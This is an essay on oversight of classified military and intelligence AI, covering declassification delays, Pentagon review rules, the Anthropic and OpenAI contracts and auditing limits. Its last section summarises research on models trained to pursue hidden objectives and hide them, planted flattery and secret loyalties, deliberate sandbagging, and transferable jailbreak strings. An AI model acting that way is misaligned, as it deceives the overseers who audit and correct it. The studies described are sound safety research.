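Agencies declassified over 1 billion pages between October 1995 and September 2004, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report to the President on Declassification*. In fiscal 2016 they kept most of what they reviewed classified, releasing 43.9 million of 102.2 million pages, or 43 percent, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). The share declassified in fiscal 2014 was the same, infoDOCKET reports. Both totals combine automatic declassification with other kinds of review.

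The 2009 order also created a National Declassification Center to coordinate the work, and President Obama gave it until December 2013 to clear a backlog of 400 million pages. After 18 months it had finished less than 5 percent, according to FAS's *An Update from the National Declassification Center*, though it had released 92 percent of the 18 million pages reviewed by then. By 2015 the release rate had dropped to 59 percent, or 77 million of the 130 million pages fully processed, according to Unredacted's *Which step ensures improper withholdings are not occurring* (2015). The rate may have dropped because the center began with the easier files.

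Many of the records that go through declassification are well over 25 years old. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* (2026) lists 137 groups of records that finished the process in the spring of 2026, and the highlights with dates range from the early 1960s to the Gulf War of 1991. Some of these records may still need another review before the public can read them.

One cause of delay is that the National Archives can't declassify another agency's information. It has to send the file to that agency, which may send parts of it on to others. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls this referral process the main bottleneck for historical records. The State Department eased the problem slightly in June 2026, when it told other agencies that they no longer had to send it most information dated 2006 or earlier, according to ISOO (2026).

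Staffing is another likely cause. In fiscal 2024 the whole government had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working on declassification, of whom 390 handled automatic release. That year ISOO inspected nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify and for how long. Eight had defects, including one that did not properly specify when information should become public.

### What the declassification board found

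Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2000 to advise the president on releasing historically important records. The board can recommend releases but can't order them. The president appoints five of its nine members, and congressional leaders appoint the other four.

In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board pressed for the release of two sets of records from the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. They are a 7,000-word summary of what the president's daily intelligence briefings had reported about al-Qaeda and seventeen interview transcripts, including those with the president and vice president. The commission had wanted these records released, and the board regards the delay as typical of wider failings in the system.

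*Transforming the Security Classification System*, an earlier report by the Public Interest Declassification Board, recommends that agencies identify information that is sensitive only for a short time, keep it separate, and later release it without another review. This approach would suit AI tests. The board also wanted to abolish the extra three years that agencies get for archived records involving more than one agency.

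Officials can release secrets much faster when they choose to. In July 2026, President Trump said that the acting Director of National Intelligence, Bill Pulte, could declassify whatever he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). An official with that freedom can release only the records that suit the administration, while declassification at a fixed date also covers records that don't.

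### The Pentagon's AI classification pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for managing classified information, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The trial uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools that the Air Force developed, and was due to start on a small scale within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's single reference for all original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the department was rolling out the system.

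The Pentagon has a good case for automation. It has a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages, and in August officials acknowledged high error rates and frequent overclassification. According to ISOO, the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 old diplomatic cables by June 2024.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned Lawrence that an AI system might misclassify information faster than people do. Adversaries might also piece together a secret from several releases that are harmless on their own. A model trained on the Pentagon's past decisions could learn to overclassify as the Pentagon does. Faster processing would not by itself bring any release date forward.

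### Twenty-five years and the life of a model

Suppose an agency tests a classified AI model in June 2026 and finds a serious flaw. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT about 25 months later, which gives a rough idea of how long the classified model might stay in use. The other rows show when the finding would become public under the order's time limits, or after delays as long as those in three earlier cases.

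| Yardstick | Length | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's time in ChatGPT | 25 months | July 2028 |
| Delay before the fuller release of the CIA interrogation review | 5 years, 3 months | September 2031 |
| Delay before the release of the Energy Department's project list for fiscal 2018 | 7 years, 4 months | October 2033 |
| Release if the classifying official sets no other date | 10 years | June 2036 |
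| Time the Wilson memorandum on human experiments stayed secret | 22 years, 6 months | December 2048 |
| Automatic declassification | 25 years, counted to the end of the year | December 2051 |

By 2051, the model would have been out of use for more than 23 years. It would be too late to withdraw it, discipline the official who approved it, or warn the people it affected. Historians could still learn how the decision went wrong, and later officials might avoid a similar mistake, as happened with the radiation experiments. Some military systems stay in service for decades, so an AI model built into a weapon might stay in use much longer than GPT-4. But the Pentagon can switch models quickly, as its move away from Anthropic showed.

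### Shorter time limits

Some reformers have proposed much shorter limits for other kinds of records. Inboden suggested that studies by outside consultants be treated as unclassified unless the agency finds within 90 days that they contain secrets. He also wanted documents chosen for the State Department's official history of foreign policy to become public after three years, unless an agency reclassified them and notified Congress. Under both proposals, a document would be released if officials did nothing, whereas under most current practice it stays secret.

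For classified AI, an agency could publish a count of serious incidents within a year, sorted by severity. A total reveals little about any one system, and the agency could give a range if the total were sensitive. A low count might only mean that the agency did little testing, so it should also report how many tests it ran. The reporting requirement would need to be in a statute, with a named official to enforce it. Otherwise it could lapse, as President Clinton's requirement for a yearly count of secret research on people seems to have done.

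An agency could publish the safety findings after it retires the model, perhaps six months later. It might then delay publication by keeping an old model nominally in use, so the rule would also need a final deadline, such as three years after deployment.

### A fingerprint of the safety file

Either of these releases would come after officials had had time to alter the file. A cryptographic fingerprint, also called a hash, would expose such a change. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and an agency could publish it at once without revealing what the file contains:

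1. The agency puts the test results, the reviewers' objections and the approval decision into one digital file, m.
2. It generates a long random number, r, and keeps this secret along with the file. Without r, an outsider could guess the contents of a short file, calculate the fingerprint of the guess and see whether it matched.
3. A computer joins r and m end to end and runs them through a standard function such as SHA-256:

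   h = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

The result, h, is 64 characters long, however long the file is. The agency publishes h and the date somewhere it can't quietly edit, such as the Federal Register, and gives a sealed copy of m and r to an office outside the program. When the file is released, anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches h, the file is the same one that existed on the published date.

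Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different fingerprint. For example, the SHA-256 fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file that matches a given one. That could change over several decades, so a cautious agency would also publish a fingerprint from an unrelated function.

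If the agency blacked out part of the file, the file's fingerprint would no longer match the published one. The agency can instead fingerprint each section separately, with its own random number, and publish a fingerprint of the whole list of section fingerprints. Later it can release some sections in full and only the fingerprints of the others, and readers can still check that the released sections belong to the original file.

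A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the file was honest or complete. An agency could fingerprint both a frank version and a flattering one, then release only the flattering one, unless the rules allow only one numbered fingerprint per review. It could also claim to have lost the file, though the public would still know that the file had existed. Long before any release, a cleared inspector could use the fingerprint within weeks of an accident to check whether anyone had rewritten the file since.

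### Whether old findings help attackers

Officials could object that retiring a model doesn't make its flaws harmless. New models often share training data and methods with older ones, and an attack that works on one model can work on another. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that made small open models comply with harmful requests, and many of them also worked on commercial chatbots from other companies. A detailed account of how to fool a retired targeting system might therefore help someone fool its successor.

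This is a good reason to withhold the inputs that trigger a failure, but not to hide everything else. An attacker gains much less from learning that a flaw existed, how serious it was and who approved the model despite it. Those facts are most of what the public needs to judge the review.

The agency can also test whether the danger is real by trying the old attack on the model it now uses. If the attack fails, the case for secrecy is weaker, though a variation might still work. If it succeeds, the agency has a reason to keep the details secret, but it should have to report the flaw to its inspector general and the congressional committees. The 2009 order already limits one of its exemptions to current vulnerabilities. But if the official who classified the information chose the longest period, 25 years, the agency may not have to show that a vulnerability is still current until that period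 is nearly over.

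## How military and intelligence AI is reviewed now

Outsiders may wait decades to read the records on a classified AI system, so its safety depends on the people who review it before and during use. As of late 2026, most of these reviewers work for the agency that wants the system, and the government has rewritten many of their rules since January.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Who reviews | Who can waive them |
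|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Update due by September 3, 2026 | Three senior officials, before development and again before use | The deputy secretary of defense |
| National security memorandum on AI and its framework, October 2024 | Rescinded in June 2026 | The agency using the system | The agency's chief AI officer |
| White House memorandum, June 2026 | In force | Agencies, under a policy due by September 3, 2026 | Depends on that policy |
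| Pentagon tenets for responsible AI, 2021 | In use, but reinterpreted in January 2026 | Each military service or defense agency | No waiver needed, because the tenets are guidance |
| Intelligence agencies' AI ethics principles, 2020 | Due for revision under the June memorandum | Each intelligence agency | No waiver needed, for the same reason |

### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's most demanding review is in Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In June the White House gave the department 90 days to update it. Lawyers writing in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) thought the update could radically change the American approach. The steps below come from the January 2023 version, so some may have changed:

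1. The developers decide whether the weapon needs senior review. Several kinds don't, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack.
2. Before formal development, the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check, among other things, that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."
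3. Engineers and testers check the hardware and software, and try the weapon in realistic conditions. They test again after later changes.
4. Before anyone uses the weapon in the field, there is a second senior review. The undersecretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research.
5. Military lawyers check at both stages that the weapon complies with the law of war.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal reviews. The reviewers all work for the Pentagon, which doesn't publish a list of the weapons they have approved, although a December 2024 law requires reports to the congressional defense committees.

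The directive leaves out a lot of military AI. A model that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, so the three officials don't have to review it. The officer may have only seconds to check each suggestion, in which case a faulty ranking could be nearly as dangerous as a faulty weapon.

### The 2024 framework and what replaced it

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 covered more kinds of AI. For uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, its framework required agencies to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements in writing, for example if they would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The framework also banned a few uses, such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear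 weapons.

The June memorandum rescinded all of this, although other laws and policies may still cover some of the same uses. The White House asked for a replacement governance policy within 90 days. It was to include reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Like the old framework, those rules call for testing and impact assessments of high-impact AI and let a chief AI officer grant waivers. The replacement could closely resemble the old framework or drop most of it, depending on what officials considered appropriate. The privacy group EPIC expected little from it and, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

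The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the annex might describe specific capabilities. But if it contains duties or exceptions, a company's engineers or a member of the public could not tell whether an agency was following its own rules. The Pentagon's 1953 consent rule, which was also secret, had the same drawback.

The memorandum describes only one kind of waiver in detail, and it applies to contracts. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, but an agency head can make an exception for up to a year. The agency head must personally report the exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a comparable report from an official who skips a safety test.

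The memorandum also asks for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money, and for a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Both could help reviewers. The experts would be obvious candidates for outside reviewers, but the memorandum describes their job only as supporting federal work on AI.

Intelligence agencies also have ethics principles and a longer guide, both from 2020. Under the guide, staff should ask what a system is for, who is accountable for it and how they have tested it, and should consult the agency's lawyers and its privacy and civil liberties officers. These officers can know a secret program well, but they work for the agency and have no general power to stop a project. The agencies must now align their AI policies with the June memorandum and review them every year.

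### Testing as a barrier

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on January 9 that put speed first. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, a Barrier Removal Board now meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless a statute imposes it. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named testing and evaluation among the barriers, along with data sharing, contracting, and permission to run software on military networks.

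Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it. But the directive reserves waivers of its senior reviews for the deputy secretary, and it is unclear which rule would take precedence. Congress could settle the matter by writing the safeguards into law. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and the board could not waive any that became law.

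The undersecretary for research and engineering is responsible for speeding up military AI and for several of the checks on it. The team that removes barriers works in the undersecretary's office. Since August 2025 the undersecretary has also overseen the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes responsible AI across the department and used to report to the deputy secretary. Under the 2023 directive, the undersecretary is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

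The strategy also changed the department's definition of responsible AI, which now includes using models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) reports that the strategy requires "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services. A company that forbids a lawful but dangerous use would therefore be violating the department's definition of responsible AI.

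Hegseth defended this in a January speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment," meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. An enemy with better AI could also kill soldiers and civilians. But the department originally presented responsible AI as a way to move faster, because troops hesitate to rely on tools they don't trust.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's closest equivalent to an independent safety reviewer. Congress created the office in 1983, after complaints that the services were too lenient in testing their own weapons. The director must be confirmed by the Senate and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. The department generally can't put a major weapon into full production until the director has reported on its tests. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing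 AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated other testing and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but the cut left fewer people to check them while the department was buying much more AI. The production rule also suits a missile better than a commercial AI model, which the military can start using as a service and which may change every few months.

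### The GAO's survey of ten projects

The best public evidence on how these rules work in practice comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress published on October 14, 2026. GAO selected ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) says the survey took place between June and August 2025, with project details updated to March 2026.

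The GAO compared the projects with six tenets for responsible AI that the deputy secretary had set out in 2021. They cover governance, troops' trust in the systems, safeguards throughout a product's life, the requirements a product must meet, cooperation with others such as allies, and staff training. The officials answered as follows:

| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Governance | All ten components had taken at least one step. |
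| Oversight bodies | Nine had set one up or started to. |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them. |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said their project had none. |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, and three did not know. |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, and four had not. |

So projects often had an oversight body even though the engineers' requirements didn't reflect the guidelines it was supposed to oversee. The four officials who had found no operational risks may have had safe projects, or nobody may have looked hard enough. A survey can't show which is true because it records what officials report about their own work. The GAO also warned that the ten projects don't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher.

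Outsiders have no complete list to check that count against. The GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI that the Pentagon is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other agencies file.

The officials had several reasons for falling short. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Officials also wanted more access to people who understood the guidelines. But the responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the others while it reorganized the office.

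According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force reported that too little information was available about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of companies' proprietary models. A cleared official could therefore be allowed to examine a secret system but lack the software to test it and enough information about the model inside it.

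The council that coordinates this work also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said they ran into problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The AI office blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The council later met again, but it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

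The department was also slow to carry out its 2022 plan for responsible AI. By April 2026 it had finished 35 of the plan's 64 tasks, or 55 percent, against a target of 76 percent for the end of fiscal 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The AI office counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether they made the systems more trustworthy, so completing the plan would not have shown that military AI was safe.

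The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by October 22.

### Anthropic's refusal and the courts

Since companies now supply many of the models, they might catch problems that the agencies miss. Anthropic, which signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, tried to set limits in advance on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and later clashed with the Pentagon over them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected what the department called its "best and final offer," according to *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026). In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, and Hegseth moved to label it a supply chain risk.

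The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

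Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The military's worry makes sense, because a tool that stopped working during an operation could get people killed. But a supplier that can change its model is also one of the few outsiders able to stop misuse. After this ruling, a company that keeps that ability has to consider that the Pentagon may treat it as a security risk.

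Anthropic objected to what the military might do under a future contract, so it did not have to prove that anyone had misused Claude. A reviewer who found actual misuse would have a stronger case but probably could not make it in public.

### OpenAI's agreement as a form of review

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks in late February and kept some control over how its models run. The agreement can be examined as a form of review because OpenAI's staff know the models well and are not government employees. The published terms predate the department's May agreements with eight companies and the June memorandum, so they may have changed.

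The contract allows "all lawful purposes", with limits. The military may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit depends heavily on the department's own policy. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may rule out less than it appears to.

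OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the law and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen the limits. But in the passages OpenAI has published, only the sentence about testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09. The clause about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, so the department could argue that its current policy applies.

The company relies more on running the models only in the cloud. It doesn't install them on "edge devices," such as a computer inside a drone, which it argues a fully autonomous weapon would need. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but weaker for a weapon that receives its targets over a network from a model in a data center.

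OpenAI also keeps control of the safeguards, which include classifiers, programs that detect particular kinds of request or answer. In principle, classifiers can check far more activity than a human reviewer could. But they work from the text of a request, which often doesn't show its purpose. If an analyst asks a model to find patterns in a set of phone locations, the request may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans at a protest.

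The customer may also want weaker safeguards. Records released in a lawsuit showed that the Pentagon asked for an OpenAI tool that seldom refused requests. OpenAI says it won't remove important safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

On March 2, OpenAI added terms that bar the military from intentionally using the system to spy on Americans at home, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The limit on purchased data closes a gap, since agencies can buy location data without a warrant. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. But because the terms use words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate," they may not protect Americans whose messages an agency collects while monitoring foreigners, as often happens under Section 702.

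OpenAI says that its engineers will work alongside the government's staff, and that safety and alignment researchers with clearances will be "in the loop." The announcement doesn't explain what being in the loop involves, so much of what these researchers can do has to be worked out from the general rules on secrecy:

| Question | What the published terms and secrecy rules suggest |
|---|---|
| What can they see? | Probably technical failures, which OpenAI needs to fix. They can see the data or the purpose of a mission only if the government decides that they need to know. |
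| What can they stop? | The terms give them no power to halt a use. They can presumably ask colleagues to adjust the classifiers, and the company can end the contract if the government breaks it. |
| What can they publish? | Nothing classified without the government's permission. |
| Whom do they answer to? | OpenAI employs them, and the government controls their clearances. |

Ending the contract is a drastic response to one doubtful use. The company would lose the business and any chance of observing what the military did next. The executives who had to decide might also lack the clearance to hear the full case against the government. The June memorandum has made smaller steps harder too, because it bars suppliers from changing a system without approval. If a new classifier blocked requests that soldiers depended on, the government could argue that adding it required approval.

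The researchers' independence is weak because their employer earns money from the customer it is checking, and that customer can end their access. The outside lawyers at the surveillance court also needed government clearances, but the court they worked for had no contract to lose. A worried OpenAI researcher could use the official whistleblower route, although the urgent concern law applies only if the problem involves an intelligence activity.

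The arrangement is still useful for safety. People who helped build a model are more likely than an ordinary auditor to recognize when it is failing, and they may be present when it does. An engineer can often show, for example, that a model misreads images. The arrangement is less useful for ethics, because the company has already agreed that the customer may use the model for all lawful purposes, including some that many people would find wrong.

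The department also planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials to discuss new capabilities and privacy. OpenAI expected it to be an important forum. Nothing in the description gives the group access to particular projects or a duty to publish.

### When a company's own research becomes secret

AI research that a company began on its own can also become secret. Suppose a company working on cryptography used AI to find a weakness in a common cipher that protects messages and payments. The NSA might ask it to pause the research, or to limit further work to a small team with clearances. If the company agreed, the findings would in effect be secret, even though no official had classified them.

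The 2009 order lets the government classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it, so it can't classify whatever a company discovers. A company's own research could come under the order if it continued as a joint project with the NSA. A 1951 law also lets the government impose secrecy on a patent application. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order imposed on George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had designed an encryption device, but the government withdrew it after protests. In the early 1980s some cryptographers agreed to a voluntary system of sending papers to the NSA before publication.

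The NSA would have good reason to ask for a delay before a method for breaking a common cipher is published, since criminals could use the method until the cipher was replaced. But the agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it may want to keep secret a weakness that most computer users would want fixed. Outside cryptographers normally find mistakes in such research by trying to reproduce it, and few could do so if only a small cleared team had the results.

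A company could refuse such a request while the research was still its own, but it would have much less freedom after signing an agreement to keep the work secret.

### Britain's defence AI ethics panel

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 and named its members in June 2022, when it published its policy on the responsible use of AI. A senior official chaired the panel. The members included academics in ethics and law, people from defence companies, and a campaigner from Article 36, a group that wants legal limits on autonomous weapons.

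The ministry panel's mix of members is more independent than anything in the Pentagon's current process, since some had publicly criticized the kind of weapon that the ministry might buy. The panel also included people who knew how companies build such systems. But it only advises, and it discusses the ministry's general approach instead of approving individual projects. Its members see only what officials bring to them, so they could not object to a secret targeting system they didn't know about.

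Officials inside the ministry review individual systems. Under rules issued in November 2024, each major part of the organization has a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The panel might improve those rules, but it has no right to inspect the cases the officers decide.

The ministry has released minutes of some of the panel's meetings, which show what subjects the members discussed. The public knows less than that about OpenAI's cleared researchers. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons asked for more, including a wider remit for the panel and regular publication of its agendas and minutes. The minutes were easier to publish because the panel mostly discussed policy. If its members started inspecting secret systems, they would learn much more, but the ministry would probably publish less.

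### How these checks meet the five conditions

| Condition | The Pentagon's own review | OpenAI's agreement | Britain's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project reaches the reviewer | Yes for many autonomous weapons, less reliably for other AI | Yes for work on OpenAI's models | Rarely, because the panel discusses policy |
| The reviewer gets the facts | In part, since tools and details of the models can be missing | Good on the model, uncertain on the mission | Only what officials present |
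| The reviewer understands them and is independent | Few specialists, and little independence | Strong expertise, but a financial interest in the contract | Good expertise and mostly independent members |
| An objection can stop or change the work | Yes, if a senior official agrees | Mainly by ending the contract | No |
| A record survives | Internal files, with some findings made public by the GAO | No public commitment | Some published minutes |

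These ratings come mostly from published rules and the organizations' own accounts, so actual practice could be better or worse. For example, an OpenAI researcher on good terms with a commander might get a bad use stopped with a phone call, or an undersecretary in a hurry might approve a weapon after reading a one-page summary.

The Pentagon has the most power to stop a dangerous system, OpenAI knows the most about its models, and the British panel is the most independent. One body would struggle to combine all three strengths, because people usually learn about secret systems through a job or contract that limits their independence. Some of the gaps are administrative. The Pentagon could fill seven posts and make its responsible AI tools work on classified networks without revealing secrets.

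## Tests of what auditors with limited access can find

An independent auditor sees only what the owner of an AI system allows. Researchers can measure the effect of this limit by hiding a flaw in a model and recording which auditors find it. A few outsiders have also reviewed AI developers' confidential files and explained publicly how the files affected their conclusions, which provides a second kind of evidence.

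### Levels of access

| Access | What it lets an auditor do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Send the model prompts and read its replies | Behavior that none of the prompts triggered |
| Reasoning | Read the text in which the model works through a problem before answering | Anything that never appears in that text |
| Weights | Examine or alter the numbers inside the model that determine its answers | Whatever the auditor's tools can't interpret |
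| Training data | Search the material the model learned from | Effects that nobody could predict from the data |
| Staff and documents | Find out how people use and monitor the model | What staff don't know or won't discuss |

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, mainly by sending it tasks and reading the results (METR 2026). The evaluators used 38 of their hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model they had tested could solve. They had too few hard tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. They still concluded, partly from a little extra information Anthropic had given them, that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

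Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of testing only a finished model. A dangerous model might do harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and the model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in wider access, but the experiments partly support its case.

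### A model with a planted objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue a secret aim, and four other teams had three days to find it.

The aim involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained the model on invented documents describing the errors and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also began exploiting the errors it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

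Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data. All three found the aim, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read replies, did not find it.

The successful teams looked for odd behavior in conversation and searched the training data for an explanation. Some also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often label, and found pieces related to reward models.

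This is good evidence that access can matter a great deal, but it comes from one model and only one team with restricted access, and that team might have failed for other reasons. Searching the data was also unusually productive because the invented documents described the errors in plain English, which may not be the case for a flaw that arises by accident.

The fourth team might also have done better with another method. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message. A model trained to keep a secret in its own answers may reveal it when writing as the user. The auditor can do this without the model's weights, but needs control over the format of the model's input, which ordinary chat products don't offer. Small differences in the terms of access can therefore matter as much as the broad level of access.

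### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

A newer experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), covers many more cases. The researchers planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. They taught each behavior either through documents describing it or through example conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

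The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
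| Continuing raw text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer the auditor has begun, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the weights. The apparent conflict with the 2025 result may arise because the agent in the newer experiment could not search the training data, which had helped the successful human teams. The weights may be less useful to an auditor than the training data, at least with current tools. That would be a problem for audits of a classified model, because its training data may include intelligence reports that the agency is especially reluctant to share.

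The results also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behavior. Having the model continue raw text worked in 86.6 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The gains were much smaller on models that had learned from example conversations, and mostly vanished when those models also had the stronger training. An auditor of a real secret model wouldn't know how it had been trained.

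Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could fail to benefit from a tool that turned up good evidence, either because it rarely used the tool or because it couldn't tell the useful output from the noise. A more capable agent might do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best auditors could achieve in late 2026, though they are more useful for comparing tools.

Some flaws are hard to find even when auditors have the model's weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Questioning failed because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Training a suspect model briefly on a correct answer brought out its full ability, but this sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model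 had been underperforming on purpose. An auditor who may not retrain a model can't use this method.

### What reviewers found in confidential files

Auditors' findings in tests with planted flaws can be checked against a known answer, which real reviews lack. But a reviewer who reads a confidential file can at least compare it with the public version.

In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards. Examples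 that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So, in METR's judgment, the published report made the monitoring look better than it was. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it, but that doesn't change the effect on readers.

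An earlier review shows why a reviewer's verdict isn't enough. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate, and said they would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. They criticized a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A public statement that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have omitted these problems.

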